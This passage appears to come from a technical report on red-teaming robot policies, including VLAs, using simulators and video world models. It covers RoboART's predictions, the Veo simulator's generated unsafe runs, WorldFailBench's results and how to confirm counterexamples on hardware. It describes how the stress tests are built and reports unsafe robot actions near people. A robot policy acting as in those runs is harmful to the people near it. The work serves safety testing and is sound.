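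This experiment shows that training on scenes found in simulation can help on hardware, but it does not show that the simulated failures would recur there. The extra training could help even if none of the failures recurred, because it covers more bowl positions. To measure recurrence, a tester could physically rebuild a random sample of counterexamples and some scenes that passed in simulation, then compare how often the robot fails in each group.

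### Predictive red teaming

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, avoid building a simulator by starting from real camera images. Their method, RoboART, predicts how far a change in the surroundings will lower a policy's success rate. It works as follows:

1. The tester measures the policy's success rate in ordinary conditions and collects images from the start of ordinary runs.
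2. An image-editing model changes these images according to a written instruction, for example to add a person near the table. It makes four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects all four.
3. The policy processes each edited image. A program compares the policy's internal activity with its activity on ordinary training images, and calculates the average distance to the closest few.
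4. The program sets a threshold so that the share of ordinary images beyond it matches the known failure rate. If the policy fails 35% of ordinary runs, about 35% of the ordinary images lie beyond the threshold.
5. The predicted success rate after the change is the share of edited images that lie within the threshold. If 90 of 100 edited images lie beyond it, the prediction is 10%.
6. The tester makes the same change around the real robot and checks the prediction.

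Majumdar and colleagues tested two diffusion policies, neither of them a VLA, that grasped objects and succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. They tested twelve changes to these conditions: three colours of light, three table colours, four added objects, a person near the table and a different table height. They ran each policy at least 20 times under each change, for more than 500 physical trials in total.

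RoboART's predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Majumdar and colleagues describe both errors as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That is fair for the first policy, since 20 trials alone would produce an average error of up to about 9 points, but the second policy's error is about twice that. RoboART correctly predicted that a change in table height would affect one policy much more than a person standing nearby. That policy's success rate fell to about 10% when the table height changed by a few centimetres but hardly changed when a person stood nearby.

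Poor image editing was probably not the main cause of these errors. With real images of the changed scenes instead of edited ones, the average errors were 20 and 21 points, although the team had only about 20 real images per change. A more basic limit is that RoboART analyzes only the start of a run, so it can miss later problems. It also can't detect changes that don't show in an image, such as a heavier cup.

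RoboART's main drawback for safety testing is that it predicts task success, not harm. The policy could still grasp objects with a person nearby, but that result doesn't show how close the arm came to the person.

The predictions helped the team decide what to train on. It collected about an hour of demonstrations under each of the three changes that RoboART had predicted would be worst for one policy. After further training, that policy's success rate under those changes was two to seven times as high, and it also improved under other light and table colours. The team had chosen all twelve changes in advance, but suggests exploring more changes similar to the worst ones. RoboART would then be a guided search that needs physical trials mainly to confirm its predictions.

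### Running a policy inside a video model

A video world model can generate a whole run. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, used a version of the video generator Veo 2 that the team had trained further on robot recordings. Given the current camera images and a series of planned arm positions, the model generates the next images from the robot's four cameras. The policy responds to the generated images with new movements, and the loop continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

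The team compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics VLA on a two-armed robot, using five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. It ran more than 1,600 physical trials, including later tests with changed scenes. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved.

To change the scenes, the team used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, and rebuilt these scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across the four kinds of change was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. With only four points, unrelated numbers would reach 0.86 or more about 7% of the time, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The videos also revealed a cause of failure, as the robot often went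 for a more familiar object, such as a banana, when asked for an unfamiliar one, such as a pink brush.

The Gemini Robotics team also used the model to look for unsafe behaviour. It generated pairs of scenes and instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only those that contained a hazard and were ambiguous, for example because a person's hand was in the workspace. Recognising the danger also had to require both the image and the instruction. This excluded instructions that are dangerous in any scene, which a separate filter could block without running the policy.

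In one generated run, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team repeated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. A tester could find some real dangers this way without first exposing a person to them. The team doesn't report how many generated scenes led to unsafe behaviour or how many of those failures did not recur on the real robot, so *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) classes the safety findings as qualitative. The method was not falsification search, because the scene generator didn't learn from earlier runs.

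An optimizer could choose the scenes instead, but it would need a score. A physics simulator can provide the force on a hand or the hand's distance from a blade, whereas a video contains only pixels. The tester would have to estimate distances from the images or rely on a model judge, which can make errors.

### What the video models of 2026 get wrong

Newer video models agree more closely with real success rates. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reported a correlation of 0.989 with real tests, using a vision-language model instead of people to score the videos. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reported 0.983 for six policies, each with the same 90 sessions. In that test, the video model predicted the effects of movements the policy had already made, so the policy never had to react to generated images.

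A video model can predict average success well and still be wrong about individual failures. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier video models sometimes showed a robot completing its task after a failed grasp. Based on a line fitted to the earlier models' results, a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed in about 9% of generated runs. The paper's own model reduced the average error in success rates, measured against a physics simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

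*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined how policies fail in seven video models. Its most relevant test for falsification used 60 pairs of scenes from the simulator RoboTwin. The team selected pairs in which the scenes differed only in the position, angle or size of an object, but the policy's success rate in the simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points. The table compares the best video model for each kind of change with a rerun of the simulator.

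| What differed | Best video model: correct direction of change | Simulator rerun: correct direction | Best video model: average error in size of change | Simulator rerun: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 68.5% | 100% | 46 points | 0.5 points |
| Angle | 59.0% | 95% | 49 points | 1 point |
| Size | 75.8% | 100% | 50 points | 2 points |

In 400 of 420 comparisons, the video models understated the difference. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Two of the models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement.

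Some of these models may have a sharp boundary between success and failure but in the wrong place, which would also produce little change between the two chosen scenes. Either error is serious because a falsifier is meant to find where failures begin. The benchmark also includes 400 real runs by a humanoid robot, but the tests of nearby scenes used only simulation, so their results measure agreement with a simulator, not reality.

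The video model that best predicted how often policies succeeded was poor at predicting the stage of the task at which they failed. Its correlation was 0.597 for success but only 0.052 for failure stage. An engineer relying on its videos could try to fix the wrong part of the task.

*StressDream* (2026) steers a video model towards failures that a tester describes in words, to reveal dangers that ordinary generation may miss. This can help a robot choose movements that remain safe even under pessimistic predictions. The results are harder to interpret as a test of a policy, because the steering changes how the simulated world responds to the robot's movements. If the model makes a cup slip from a firm grip, the fault may lie in the generated video rather than in the policy. A tester would need to estimate how likely the event is, as in adaptive stress testing.

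### Why an optimizer finds a simulator's errors

Every simulator makes some scenes look more dangerous than they are and others safer. An optimizer searches for the lowest safety scores, so it favours scenes where the simulator exaggerates the danger.

Suppose a real robot would stay 5 cm clear of its safety limit in every scene, but the simulator's margins have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Each scene then has a 0.6% chance of showing a false violation. Among 500 scenes, about three will show one, and the lowest margin will average about −1 cm. A search that reports only its worst result will therefore usually report a violation that wouldn't happen on the real robot.

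Simulator errors, like a faulty judge's, are a worse problem if they follow a pattern. For example, if the simulator makes cups too slippery near the edge of a table, an optimizer can learn to put cups there, and most of its later tests will produce the same false alarm. In *Where World Models Break*, searches that targeted a model's errors found them far more often than random testing did. A falsifier searches for violations rather than model errors, but it gets the same reward for a false violation as for a real one.

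Another weakness of learned simulators is that they are less reliable in situations unlike their training data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an error in the simulator. A search for unusual failures is designed to reach new states, so a high correlation on ordinary scenes doesn't show that the simulator will be accurate on the scenes the search selects.

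Measuring a false-alarm rate requires counting the simulated counterexamples that do not recur on the robot. The hardware trials of RedVLA and Q-DEG did not produce that count. In the Veo results, policies succeeded more often in reality than in generated video, so some of the generated failures were false alarms. For example, if a policy succeeded in 80% of real runs and 60% of generated ones, at least half of the generated failures would not have happened on the robot. The video models that *DreamTrue* improved on had the opposite fault of turning failures into successes, so a tester can't assume that simulator errors always overstate the risk.

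### Checking counterexamples before trusting them

A second simulator can remove many false alarms with little extra work. Suppose a search returns 100 counterexamples, of which 40 are real. If the second simulator reproduces 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones, 48 remain, and 36 of them are real. The share of real failures rises from 40% to 75%, but four real failures are discarded.

The tester can also use both simulators during the search and give the optimizer the higher of the two scores, so that a scene counts as a failure only if the robot fails in both. This takes twice as many simulations and protects only against errors that the simulators don't share. For example, two physics simulators that treat friction in the same way may both produce the same false failure.

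A video model and a physics simulator are more likely to make different errors than two simulators of the same kind, but a failure that appears in only one of them may still be real. Given the results of *WorldFailBench*, a video model might well fail to reproduce a real failure that depends on turning a bottle by 20 degrees. Testers should therefore also run some of the counterexamples that the video model fails to reproduce on the real robot.

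On a physical robot, the tester can replace the knife with a blunt copy and the person's hand with a dummy, and limit the arm's speed if that doesn't change how the policy behaves. Each scene needs several runs, partly because nobody can put a cup back in exactly the same place. If 24 of 30 randomly chosen counterexamples recur, the estimated false-alarm rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 39%. Running each of the 30 scenes five times, at three minutes per run, would take seven and a half hours, plus the time to rearrange the objects.

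A short search could run entirely on the robot. RedVLA needs at most ten runs per scene once someone has placed the hazard, which would take about half an hour at three minutes per run. A team could therefore repeat its search on a physical robot with a dummy knife, and the optimizer would have no simulator errors to exploit.

A simulator can also miss failures, so some of the physical trials should use scenes that passed in simulation, including a few that passed by a small margin and a few drawn at random. If the robot touches the dummy hand in one of these trials, the simulator underestimates the risk in that scene, and engineers can correct the simulator before running the search again.
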